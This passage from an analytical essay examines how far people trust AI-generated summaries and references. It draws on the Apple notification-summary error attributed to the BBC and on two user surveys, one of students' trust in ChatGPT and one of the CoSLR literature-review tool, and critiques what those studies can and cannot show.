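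Readers could easily have checked the summary, since the full notifications were one tap away and in a language they could read. But people glance at a lock screen to avoid opening anything, and "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" is short, grammatical and unsurprising for a man in custody on a murder charge. Readers also had little reason to ask how far they trusted Apple's software, because the sentence appeared under the BBC's name. The journalists who had written the original were best placed to notice the error.

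The case shows that errors of this kind reached the public, but a few famous examples aren't enough to estimate how often the errors occurred or how many people believed them. The suspension was Apple's response to complaints from publishers, so it isn't evidence that users lost trust. The warning that came with the new version is the same for every summary, so it may make people more cautious without helping them tell which summaries are wrong.

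### Two surveys of users

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and producing citations was among the tasks they trusted it with least. Yet confidence in its referencing correlated more strongly with overall trust than confidence in any other task. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, because ChatGPT was known to invent references.

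The correlation shows that students with more confidence than their peers in ChatGPT's references also tended to trust it more overall. This could happen even if nearly all of them had little confidence in the references. A general liking for ChatGPT could also have raised both ratings. The correlations for other tasks could have been weaker because those ratings varied less. Bouyzourn and Birch didn't test whether the students who trusted the references had used any false ones.

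Their other results fit the idea that trust depends on which errors people discover. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5, against 2.85 for the rest. Those who said they understood how language models work rated theirs at 3.06, against 3.35 for those who didn't or weren't sure, a difference that is only just significant (*p* = 0.049). One postgraduate said in an interview that his trust had grown until he looked up some references and found that they didn't exist. Frequent users who never look up references may miss such errors and keep trusting ChatGPT.

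In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a tool that uses GPT-4o to help researchers search for papers, choose among them and write a literature review. The tool pauses at three points until the researcher approves its output. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers, filled in a questionnaire. When asked how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking, 22 of them (35%) chose 4 or 5 out of 5.

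Participants' average rating for trust in unchecked summaries was 3.02, almost exactly neutral and lower than for any other positively worded statement. The sample was so small that the share with high trust could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to almost half. Participants who trusted the summaries more also tended to expect the tool to save them more time (a rank correlation of 0.30). Islam and colleagues worry that such users will save time by approving drafts without reading them.

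That worry is reasonable, but they didn't measure how accurate the summaries were or how carefully anyone checked them. A participant might have given a high rating after reading a good summary closely, or after clicking "approve" three times in 15 minutes. Recording how long each participant spent at the three checkpoints, and planting a few errors in the drafts, would distinguish these cases. The errors could include overstated conclusions of the kind language models often add to science summaries, which a researcher would catch only by going back to the papers.
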